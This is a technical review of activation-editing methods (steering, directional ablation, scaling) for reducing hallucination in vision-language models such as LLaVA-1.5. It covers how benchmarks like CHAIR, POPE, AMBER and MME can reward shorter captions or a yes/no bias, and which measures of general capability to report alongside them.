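# Reducing hallucination by altering the internal representations of vision-language models: the cost to general capability

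## What is changed inside the model, and the tests used

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. It sometimes describes things that the image does not contain, an error called hallucination. One group of remedies leaves the model's trained weights unchanged and alters the numbers that the model computes while it answers. The researcher adds a vector to those numbers, subtracts part of them, or reduces the output of one component. The model uses the same numbers for everything else it does, so an edit that makes it invent fewer objects may also shorten its descriptions, make it reject true statements or lower its scores on unrelated tasks.

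### From image to tokens

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long vector of numbers called an embedding. To make the model accept a picture, designers turn the picture into vectors of the same size. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this, used in LLaVA, an open VLM. An image encoder g converts the image X into a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X), and a matrix W maps those features into the word embedding space, H = W·Z. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence.

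*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the successor model, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder divides the image into 24 rows of 24 patches and produces one vector for each, according to *Imp* (2024), so a ten-word question shares the input sequence with 576 image tokens. The encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, while the language model that receives its output has 7 billion or more and was trained on text before it received any images. The interventions described here act mostly inside the language model.

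Not every VLM is built this way. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, compared five models and found several arrangements. In Llama-3.2-Vision, for instance, 8 of the 40 layers are cross-attention layers, through which the text tokens get information from the image. The main sequence has no image tokens, so an edit aimed at them there could not be applied.

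### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP sublayers

For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. The five models that Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied have between 28 and 48 layers, each with one attention sublayer and one MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). With the normalisation steps left out, a typical layer computes:

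x̃ = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. This lets a head carry information from an image patch to the word the model is about to produce. The MLP sublayer transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

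An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so a change to an activation at layer 10 reaches every later layer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, distinguishes edits to the residual stream from edits to attention. Editing the residual stream changes the information available to later components, while editing attention can change which tokens contribute to the current update.

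### What counts as a hallucination

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines multimodal hallucination as generated text that contradicts visual facts. From here on, the term also includes statements that the image does not support.

Object hallucination is when a model mentions an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, though the picture had no bench. Attribute hallucination is when a model gives a real object a wrong property. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides these errors into state (such as colour or shape), number and action, so describing a dog that is lying down as running is an attribute error. Relation hallucination is when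 a model misstates the relation between two objects. *AMBER* tests only one such relation, direct contact.

Models tend to invent plausible objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined four models on COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. On average, about half of the objects the models invented in an image were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In images containing a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. These results fit the idea that the models add objects that usually appear with those in the image, and they later shaped the design of the tests.

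### Three ways to edit an activation

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a behaviour, such as hallucinating. They often estimate it by comparing average activations on hallucinated and faithful examples. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the strength of the shift. If d points towards hallucination, α must be negative to reduce it. The shift αd does not depend on h, so it moves an activation with little of the unwanted component as far as one with a lot.

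Removal, also called directional ablation, takes the current activation into account. Pang and colleagues use the formula

x′ = x − α r̂ r̂ᵀx, with α ≥ 0

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. The product r̂ᵀx is a single number, the extent of x along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ turns it back into a vector, and the formula subtracts α times that vector from x.

For example, in two dimensions, let x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0). Then r̂ᵀx = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the part of x along r̂ is (3, 0).

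| α | Vector subtracted | Result x′ | Length of x′ (originally 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 4) | 4.27 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| 2 | (6, 0) | (−3, 4) | 5 |

The second coordinate stays at 4 throughout. At α = 0.5, half of the component along r̂ remains, and at α = 1 none does. Values above 1 reverse the component's sign. At α = 2, the activation is the mirror image of the original, with the same length.

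Each edit multiplies the component along r̂ by 1 − α, so repeated edits compound. Pang and colleagues apply theirs twice in every layer, before and after attention. If the model left this component unchanged between two edits, α = 0.5 would reduce it to a quarter of its original value and α = 2 would restore it. In practice the layers do change it, so the formula alone does not determine the net effect of a given α.

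Steering can reproduce full removal for one activation but not for all. Adding −3 times (1, 0) to (3, 4) gives (0, 4), the same result as removal with α = 1. The same addition turns (1, 4) into (−2, 4), which overshoots, while removal again gives (0, 4).

Scaling needs no direction. It multiplies the whole output h of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP sublayer, before that output joins the residual stream:

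h′ = s·h

Liu, Zhong and colleagues tried s = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on attention and MLP sublayers that their analysis had linked to hallucination. At s = 0, the sublayer contributes nothing. At s = 0.5, an output of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2), so both coordinates shrink, including the one that removal along r̂ would have left unchanged. The settings of the three operations are not comparable, because the effect of α in steering depends on the length of d, α in removal is a proportion, and a smaller s in scaling means a stronger intervention.

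There is good reason to expect these edits to harm general capability. A direction computed from two sets of examples captures whatever distinguishes the sets, and hallucinated answers differ from faithful ones in more than accuracy. They may be longer, more confident or richer in visual detail. When Li and colleagues reworded the caption request, LLaVA's captions grew by about 40 percent on average, and the share containing an invented object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. Subtracting a direction that partly encodes length or detail would probably produce shorter and vaguer answers, which would contain fewer errors for that reason alone. Scaling has a similar problem, because a component linked to hallucination may also have other functions. Huang cites an edit to selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, that raised the share of answers both true and informative from 30.5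 to 42.3 percent but also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text (its cross-entropy) from 2.16 to 2.41.

### Tests of hallucination

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, scores free descriptions. Rohrbach and colleagues defined two versions:

CHAIR_I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

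The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of the three is invented, so the caption on its own has a CHAIR_I of 0.33 and a CHAIR_S of 1. The scoring program reduces each word to the singular and uses a synonym list to match it to one of 80 COCO object categories. "Player" counts as a person, and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The list of objects present in the image draws on both the annotators' object labels and the captions people wrote, because either source alone misses some objects and makes the models look worse than they are. CHAIR does not count invented objects outside the 80 categories, or wrong colours and positions.

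Researchers now tend to ask VLMs for paragraphs, whereas the captioning models of 2018 wrote single sentences. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 new tokens. Some papers, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), also report recall, the share of objects present in the image that the caption mentions, because a model can make fewer errors just by mentioning fewer objects.

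POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced by Li and colleagues, replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image, and half are about absent objects chosen by one of three sampling schemes. The random scheme picks any absent object, the popular scheme picks the absent objects most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial scheme picks those that most often occur together with the objects shown. *Nullu* (2024), a paper on one intervention, uses 500 images per scheme with six questions each, for a total of 3,000 questions per scheme.

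The scores are accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms) and F1, which combines precision and recall. Li and colleagues also report how often the model answers "yes", which is useful because a model can get a moderate F1 by saying "yes" to almost everything. In their first results, on random sampling, MultiModal-GPT had a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 66.68, but its accuracy was 50.03 percent, about what a model would get by always saying "yes".

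AMBER combines both formats on 1,004 images, with annotations that extend to background objects such as the floor. For the descriptive half, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." Wang and colleagues then compute four quantities and average each over the responses:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are invented.
- Cover, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions.
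- Hal, the share of responses with any invented object.
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of absent things which annotators thought a model would be likely to imagine.

The other half consists of yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. Precision and recall are calculated for "no" answers, whereas POPE calculates them for "yes" answers, so recall here measures how many false suggestions the model rejects. The existence questions all concern absent objects, so a model that always said "no" would get all of them right. The AMBER score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 on the questions. LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.8 percent and an F1 of 74.7, which gives a score of 83.5. Its F1 was 83.3 for existence, 64.6 for attributes and 65.6 for relations, so a test limited to objects would have missed its weaker areas.

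MME (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers both hallucination and general capability. Of its 14 subtasks, ten test perception and four test cognition, including arithmetic and translation. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. The maximum totals are 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

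Researchers often use MME's existence, count, position and colour subtasks as a separate hallucination test, which *Generate, but Verify* (2025) calls MME-Hall. Each subtask has only 30 images and 60 questions. One changed answer can move a subtask's score by as much as 5 points (1.67 from per-question accuracy and 3.33 from per-image accuracy), so small differences between methods on this subset mean little.

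### Tests of general capability

The remaining benchmarks test abilities that the intervention was not meant to change. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning, and also comes in a Chinese version. The model answers each question several times with the options in rotated order, and it gets credit only if it is right every time. This makes lucky guesses rare, but it also means that an edit that only makes answers less stable will lower the score. When a model replies in free text, GPT-4 matches the reply to an option, and its choices agreed with human ones in 91.5 percent of cases.

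TextVQA tests whether a model can read text in images. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*. It has 45,336 questions on 28,408 images, such as what a licence plate says or which brand of crayons a photo shows, and each question has ten human answers for reference. They built the set partly because blind and partially sighted people often need help with reading text. An earlier study had found that up to 21 percent of the questions such users asked about their surroundings involved it.

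MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench use open-ended questions graded by GPT-4. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote or collected the 218 questions in *MM-Vet*, which cover 200 images. A question may require several of six capabilities: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and mathematics. One question asks what a girl in a picture will write on the board, which requires finding the right girl, reading the sum in front of her and solving it. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the final score is the average as a percentage. GPT-4's grades varied between runs even at the setting meant to prevent this, so Yu and colleagues had it grade every answer five times.

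LLaVA-Bench, which accompanied the original LLaVA, has two parts: 90 questions on 30 COCO images, and an In-the-Wild set of 60 questions on 24 more varied images, including memes and paintings. A text-only GPT-4 grades the answers using a written description of each image. It rates both the model's answer and a reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote from the description, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The published score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's. LLaVA scored 67.3 percent on the In-the-Wild part, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over three runs, but the deviation was 6.3 on questions asking for a detailed description. Because level of detail counts toward the rating, an intervention that shortens descriptions can lower this score while improving the CHAIR score.

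## Check whether the model errs less or merely says less

A model can lower its CHAIR_S, the share of captions that contain an invented object, just by mentioning fewer objects. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) compares methods on LLaVA-1.5, including SPIN, which suppresses attention heads that give little weight to the image. With SPIN, CHAIR_S fell from 47.8 to 43.2 percent, but CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that were invented, rose from 13.0 to 14.4 percent, and recall dropped from 78.9 to 73.7 percent. CHAIR_S most likely fell because the captions mentioned fewer objects.

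### What VTI and Nullu do to captions

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects in two methods. VTI (Visual and Textual Intervention), which Liu, Ye and Zou (2025) introduced in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, adds directions computed from masked images and from pairs of accurate and hallucinated captions. Nullu removes directions that separate hallucinated examples from accurate ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised VTI's strength α, CHAIR_S fell and the captions became steadily shorter. Nullu's captions stayed the same length or became slightly longer.

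A caption ends when the model chooses a special end-of-text token, EOS. To see how VTI affects that choice, Zhang and colleagues defined the EOS margin at step t:

margin_t = max_{y ≠ EOS} z_t(y) − z_t(EOS)

Here z_t(y) is the model's score for token y. If the best ordinary token scores 12 and EOS scores 9, the margin is 3. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the token with the highest score, the caption ends at the first step where the margin falls below zero. Zhang and colleagues fed the model the same fixed caption with and without VTI, so any difference in the margin came from the edit, not different wording. The margin was lower with VTI throughout the caption, which means that EOS scored higher relative to the best ordinary token, and the model stopped sooner.

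Nullu has a different side effect. It makes the model use rare tokens more often and common ones less. In ordinary text, a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common token appears about half as often as the first. This regularity, Zipf's law, gives a nearly straight falling line on a log-log plot. Nullu made the line flatter and raised its tail. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a departure from the model's normal behaviour that could lead to over-specific claims. A flatter line is weak evidence of harm by itself, since a better description might also use a more varied vocabulary.

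Their main comparison used 1,000 COCO images, a request for a detailed description and a limit of 512 new tokens. It also included MESA, the method they propose as a remedy. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Recall (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
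| MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

VTI and Nullu each lowered recall by 2.6 points, meaning the model named fewer of the objects in the image. VTI also shortened captions by 19 percent, but Nullu shortened them by only 1 percent, so caption length alone would not have revealed Nullu's drop in recall.

### How far shorter captions alone would lower the score

The following estimate uses the figures in the table but is not Zhang and colleagues' own. Suppose that each object mention is an invention with probability p, independently of the others, and that a caption contains n mentions. Then:

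CHAIR_S = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the unmodified model, p is 0.134 and CHAIR_S is 48.8 percent, so n = ln 0.512 / ln 0.866, or about 4.65 mentions per caption. VTI's captions are 81 percent as long. If the number of mentions falls in proportion, n becomes 3.79 and CHAIR_S becomes 1 − 0.866^3.79, or 42.0 percent. VTI's observed CHAIR_S is 40.7 percent, so shorter captions could account for most of its improvement.

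MESA's captions are 0.95 times as long as the originals, which gives 4.41 mentions and a predicted CHAIR_S of 47.0 percent. The actual score is far lower, at 31.0 percent. For Nullu, the predicted score is 48.5 percent and the actual score is 44.8 percent. The value of p cancels out, so these predictions depend only on the original CHAIR_S and the ratio of the two caption lengths.

The assumption of independent errors at a constant rate is wrong. One invented object probably makes a related one more likely, so errors cluster in the same captions and the true number of mentions may be well above 4.65. Mentions also do not fall in proportion to length. VTI's captions lost a fifth of their length but only a thirtieth of their recall, so the missing text held few real objects that the model had not already named.

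The third problem is that errors become more frequent as a caption goes on. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) recorded where invented objects appeared in three models' answers about 500 COCO images, and found them concentrated towards the end. Its authors suspect that the accumulating context matters more than length itself. Either way, a method that ends captions early removes the part where errors are most frequent.

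*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) provides data for checking how much this matters. The study ran unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on 400 images with limits of 64, 80 and 128 new tokens. Under greedy decoding, a lower limit cuts the same caption off earlier. CHAIR_I was 10.7 percent at 64 tokens, 13.8 at 80 and 17.9 at 128. Lowering the limit from 128 to 64 tokens reduced the average length from 84.2 words to 49.5. The constant-rate formula predicts that this reduction would lower CHAIR_S from 51.3 to 34.5 percent. CHAIR_S fell to 28.0 percent, so the formula underestimates how much shortening captions can lower the score.

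Raising the length ratio to the power 1.47 makes the formula match that steeper fall. The formula then predicts that shortening alone would bring VTI to about 39 percent, slightly better than its real score, and MESA to about 46 percent. This correction assumes that VTI's captions resemble the originals with the end cut off, which may not be true. The conclusion about MESA holds with or without the correction, because MESA's captions are too close to the original length for shortening to explain a drop of 17.8 points.

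VTI can shorten captions, but in some set-ups it reduces hallucination by more than the shortening explains. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 0.4 for captions to keep their lengths similar. On 500 images, CHAIR_S fell from 51.0 to 35.8 percent, while length fell from 102.2 to 93.8 and recall rose slightly, from 75.2 to 76.8 percent. The constant-rate formula predicts that this shortening alone would lower CHAIR_S only to 48.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found that VTI did better on a second model, Qwen-VL, than on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen-VL, CHAIR_I fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent with almost no loss of recall.

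Length is a more serious problem for the intervention that Sandhu and colleagues tested. They trained a small add-on to 32 attention heads and penalised object words whenever those heads gave little weight to the image. CHAIR_S fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent, but captions shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall fell from 78 to 70 percent. The formula predicts a CHAIR_S of 20.1 percent from the shorter length alone. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, but argue from results at fixed token limits that the gain cannot come entirely from saying less. With a limit of 64 tokens, CHAIR_S was 21.5 percent with the intervention and 28.0 percent without it.

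Captions can still differ in length under the same token limit. At 64 tokens, the edited captions averaged 27.9 words and the unedited ones 49.5, with a CHAIR_S of 28.0 percent for the unedited captions. The edited captions at 128 tokens are a closer match for these, averaging 43.7 words with a CHAIR_S of 21.5 percent. Shortening the unedited captions to 43.7 words would lower their CHAIR_S to about 25 percent. Length therefore does not explain the remaining improvement of 3 or 4 points, which is much smaller than the 30-point difference between edited and unedited captions when both have a 128-token limit.

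In *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2025) tested a method that edits the image tokens inside the language model. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR_S from 22.4 to 6.6 percent, while captions became 29 percent shorter and recall fell from 64.4 to 60.2 percent. The shorter length predicts only a modest part of the drop in CHAIR_S here. The table gives the constant-rate prediction for each case.

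| Method and model | Average length | Original CHAIR_S | Predicted from length | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.7 → 80.3 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 40.7 |
| VTI, Qwen-VL (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.4 → 70.1 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 31.4 |
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu and colleagues) | 102.2 → 93.8 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 35.8 |
| Nullu, LLaVA-1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.7 → 97.8 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 44.8 |
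| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.7 → 93.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Attention heads, LLaVA-1.5 (Sandhu and colleagues) | 61.1 → 29.6 | 37.0 | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| Image-token edit, LLaVA-NeXT (Shi and colleagues) | 167.8 → 119.5 | 22.4 | 16.5 | 6.6 |

### MESA's two-part training objective

Zhang and colleagues blame the side effects on the way researchers obtain the direction. A common method is to damage an image at random, for example with noise, and to subtract the resulting activations from those for the intact image. The difference has two parts:

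d = Δ_hall + Δ_non-hall

The first part reflects hallucination, and the second everything else that the damage changes, including word choice and the decision to stop.

MESA replaces the random damage with damage that a small network learns to produce. The network adds a bounded change δ to the image tokens, while the VLM's own weights stay fixed. Its training compares three kinds of next-token probabilities. P_ind comes from the model with δ added, and P_orig from the model with the original image. P_hall^(k) comes from the k-th of several crude degradations, which include noise, masked patches, blur, shuffled pieces and no image at all. The loss is the sum of two terms:

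L_hall = Σ_k w_k · KL(P_ind ‖ P_hall^(k))

L_preserve = KL(P_ind ‖ P_orig)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The first term therefore pushes the model towards what it would write if the image were heavily degraded. The weights w_k are larger for degradations that change the model's predictions more. The second term keeps the model near its normal predictions, but it skips the most probable tokens (about the top five) because Zhang and colleagues expect hallucinations to arise there. This lets δ change the most likely next words while discouraging changes to the less likely ones.

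After training, Zhang and colleagues record over many examples the difference between normal activations and those with δ added. They take the main axis of variation of these differences at each layer as the direction and add it to the activations of the generated tokens, with α = 1.4 for captions.

Nothing in this objective directly protects the length of a caption. The training uses the model's predictions for the first token of its answer only, a point at which stopping is hardly an option. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that MESA left the EOS margin and the Zipf curve close to those of the unmodified model. They also trained directions with each term alone:

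| Training loss | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Recall (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| L_hall only | 46.4 | 12.2 | 79.3 | 104.4 |
| L_preserve only | 41.6 | 11.2 | 75.6 | 93.8 |
| Both | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

The combination clearly works better than either term alone, but the results do not fit the roles that Zhang and colleagues assign to the terms. L_hall alone barely reduced hallucination, and its captions were longer and had higher recall than the unmodified model's. Adding L_preserve, the term meant to protect normal behaviour, produced the large fall in CHAIR_S but also lowered recall by 3.5 points. The direction from L_preserve alone lowered CHAIR_S by 7.2 points, although that loss contains no examples of hallucination. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in a fairly unspecific way. Applying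 a random direction of the same size could test this.

Other results support the claim that MESA does more than shorten captions. A variant trained on a different mix of degradations produced longer captions than the unmodified model, 106.4 against 98.7, and still lowered CHAIR_S to 39.2 percent. On Qwen-VL, the full method reduced CHAIR_S from 38.7 to 29.0 percent, while recall stayed at 72.7 and captions became slightly longer. On AMBER's descriptions, it lowered the share of invented objects from 10.6 to 6.4 percent, while Cover, the share of annotated objects mentioned, fell only from 50.9 to 50.4. VTI lowered the share of invented objects to a similar 6.7 percent but reduced Cover to 47.6.

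However, MESA does not fully preserve the model's behaviour. Its LLaVA-1.5 figures above come from greedy decoding. When the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, MESA shortened captions by 8 to 11 percent and lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points across five settings. The useful range of α is also narrow. CHAIR_S kept improving as α rose, including at 1.6, but recall dropped sharply there, so Zhang and colleagues chose 1.4.

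### Leaning towards "yes" or "no" on POPE

A model can't give shorter answers on a yes/no test, but it can raise its accuracy without getting better at recognizing objects, by changing how readily it says "yes". Psychologists distinguish sensitivity (d′), which measures how well someone tells present objects from absent ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before saying "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, steering them along a direction fitted to their own yes/no answers. In two Qwen3.5 models, the steering moved the criterion and raised accuracy by about two points, but changed d′ by no more than a few hundredths.

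The same separation is possible for VTI, Nullu and MESA, because Zhang and colleagues publish these methods' precision and recall on POPE. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so the share of "yes" answers equals 0.5 × recall / precision. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images with the "popular" sampling scheme, this gives 0.5 × 90.13 / 79.15, or 56.9 percent. In the next table, the accuracy figures are Zhang and colleagues' own, and the rest are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

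| Method | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Absent objects confirmed (%) | Present objects denied (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.2 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 9.9 | 2.00 |
| VTI | 86.4 | 42.1 | 5.7 | 21.5 | 2.37 |
| Nullu | 86.1 | 48.7 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 2.17 |
| MESA | 87.6 | 47.6 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 2.33 |

All three methods made the model answer "no" more often. With VTI, it confirmed far fewer absent objects but denied more than twice as many present ones. Neither accuracy nor precision alone would show that one kind of error fell while the other rose.

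The shift does not explain the whole gain. If the evidence for present and for absent objects follows two normal distributions of equal spread, the best criterion at the original d′ of 2.00 would give an accuracy of 84.2 percent. All three methods exceed that accuracy and have a higher d′ than the original model. MESA's advantage over VTI seems to come from a better balance between the two errors, since its d′ is no higher than VTI's. These values depend on the assumed distributions, so the small differences between methods deserve little weight.

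Whether a shift towards "no" helps depends on how often the unmodified model answers "yes". In the random setting, on questions about images from GQA, another collection, unmodified Qwen-VL confirmed only 50.3 percent of the objects that were present and answered "yes" about 26 percent of the time. MESA raised its accuracy from 74.8 to 88.0 percent, mainly by making it answer "yes" more often.

The same model can favor "yes" in one experiment and "no" in another. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to only 40.4 percent of the popular COCO questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' figures imply 56.9 percent. Yin and colleagues studied contrastive decoding methods, which run the model a second time on a corrupted input and adjust the answer using the difference between the two sets of scores. These methods edit the final scores rather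 than the activations, but the same problem arises on POPE. One method, VCD, increased "yes" answers on the random COCO questions from 39.2 to 46.4 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" 54.0 percent of the time, VCD raised that rate to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

Yin and colleagues added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, to show that the gains had little to do with vision. On the random COCO questions, this raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 86.7 to 90.2 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for VCD.

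Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, devised a stricter control. For each of 9,000 POPE questions, they added the same constant to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49 to 86.86 percent, while the best of the three contrastive methods reached 85.89. A constant contains no information about any image, so the entire gain comes from shifting the threshold between "yes" and "no". They chose the constant on the same questions they scored it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a single constant can overfit 9,000 answers only a little.

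They also found that the model had the information a real correction would need. From layer 8 onwards, a simple classifier trained on the activations could detect whether the object was present. VCD's adjustment made almost no use of this information, and pushed 96.5 percent of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". An edit to the activations could in principle do better, so these results do not show that steering fails. The constant is an easy control to run on any method, and a steering method that does no better than the constant has not been shown to improve the model's perception.

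*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) redistributes attention to reduce a bias towards "yes". One example shows what a pure change of criterion can look like in a single answer. The answer changed from "yes" to "no", but the explanation that followed still described the image in terms such as "not typical" and "unconventional".

### What to report beside the score

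Hallucination scores for captions need to be read alongside recall (or AMBER's Cover) and average length, all measured with the same prompt, token limit and decoding method. Either recall or length can mislead on its own. When Shi and colleagues strengthened their edit, CHAIR_S fell from 51.8 to 40.2 percent and captions grew about 5 percent longer, but recall dropped from 80.2 to 76.0. They describe the output of their more aggressive settings as repetitive. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) measured repetition directly and found that one of its two steering directions lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6 to 35.4 percent but raised the repetition score from 1.7 to 5.3.

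Some researchers build the check into the comparison. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) considers only settings that keep at least 95 percent of the original recall. In Zhang and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 would then need a recall of at least 73.8 percent. VTI's recall was 75.1 percent, so it would pass despite its shorter captions. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* instead cuts all captions to their first 64 tokens and recalculates CHAIR. The paper's method kept its advantage on all four models, but this check ignores the later text, where most hallucinations occur.

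Shi and colleagues combine the two sides in one number, HAR. In its balanced form it is the harmonic mean of recall r and q, where q is one minus the hallucination rate:

HAR = 2qr / (q + r)

Their published HAR values use the average of CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I as the hallucination rate. For LLaVA-NeXT, HAR rose only from 0.736 to 0.738, although CHAIR_S fell by more than two thirds. Applying the same formula to Zhang and colleagues' table gives 0.730 for both the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 and Nullu, 0.744 for VTI and 0.779 for MESA. HAR depends on the relative weight given to missed and invented objects, so it cannot replace the figures used to calculate it.

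For yes/no tests, the report should include the yes-rate next to the true share of "yes" questions. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) already gives a yes-ratio gap beside accuracy and F1. *EmotionHallucer* (2025), a test of errors about emotions, defines two useful measures:

yes-percentage difference = (number of "yes" answers − number of questions whose true answer is "yes") / number of questions

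false-positive ratio = wrong "yes" answers / all wrong answers

On the popular POPE questions in the table above, the first measure is +6.9 points for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 and −7.9 for VTI, so VTI replaced one bias with an opposite bias of about the same size. The second measure falls from 71 to 21 percent. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers their method turned into wrong ones, which a net change in accuracy does not show.

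If a model can decline to answer, its abstention rate belongs in the same table as its error rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. After an edit, it declines to answer 40 of the questions, including 10 it used to get wrong. Errors have halved, but correct answers have fallen from 80 to 50, and the error rate among answered questions has fallen only from 20 to 17 percent. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, steering did change some answers to "Uncertain".

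## Measure what general ability is lost

Recall and caption length can show that a model describes less of an image, but not whether it can still read a street sign, count the chairs in a room or solve an arithmetic problem. Those abilities need their own tests, so Huang treats preserved capability as a separate outcome to measure.

### Choose tests by the ability they check

An edit may damage one ability and spare another, so each ability at risk needs at least one test. The MMStar benchmark has 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six categories, and its makers removed questions that a model could answer without the image. MMMU has exam questions from 30 subjects, MathVista has math problems that involve pictures such as charts, and 3DSRBench tests spatial relations in three dimensions. MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) are text-only.

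| Ability | Suitable tests | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | TextVQA; text questions in MME and MM-Vet | The model has lost fine visual detail |
| Counting | MMStar's fine-grained perception questions | It recognises a kind of object but confuses the individual ones |
| Spatial relations | 3DSRBench; spatial questions in MM-Vet | It sees the objects but not how they are arranged |
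| Reasoning | MathVista, MMMU, MMStar's logic questions | It sees correctly but loses knowledge or steps of an argument |
| Long description | LLaVA-Bench; AMBER's Cover | It stops early, repeats itself or leaves things out |
| Language without an image | MMLU, GSM8K, prediction error on ordinary text | The edit has damaged the underlying language model |

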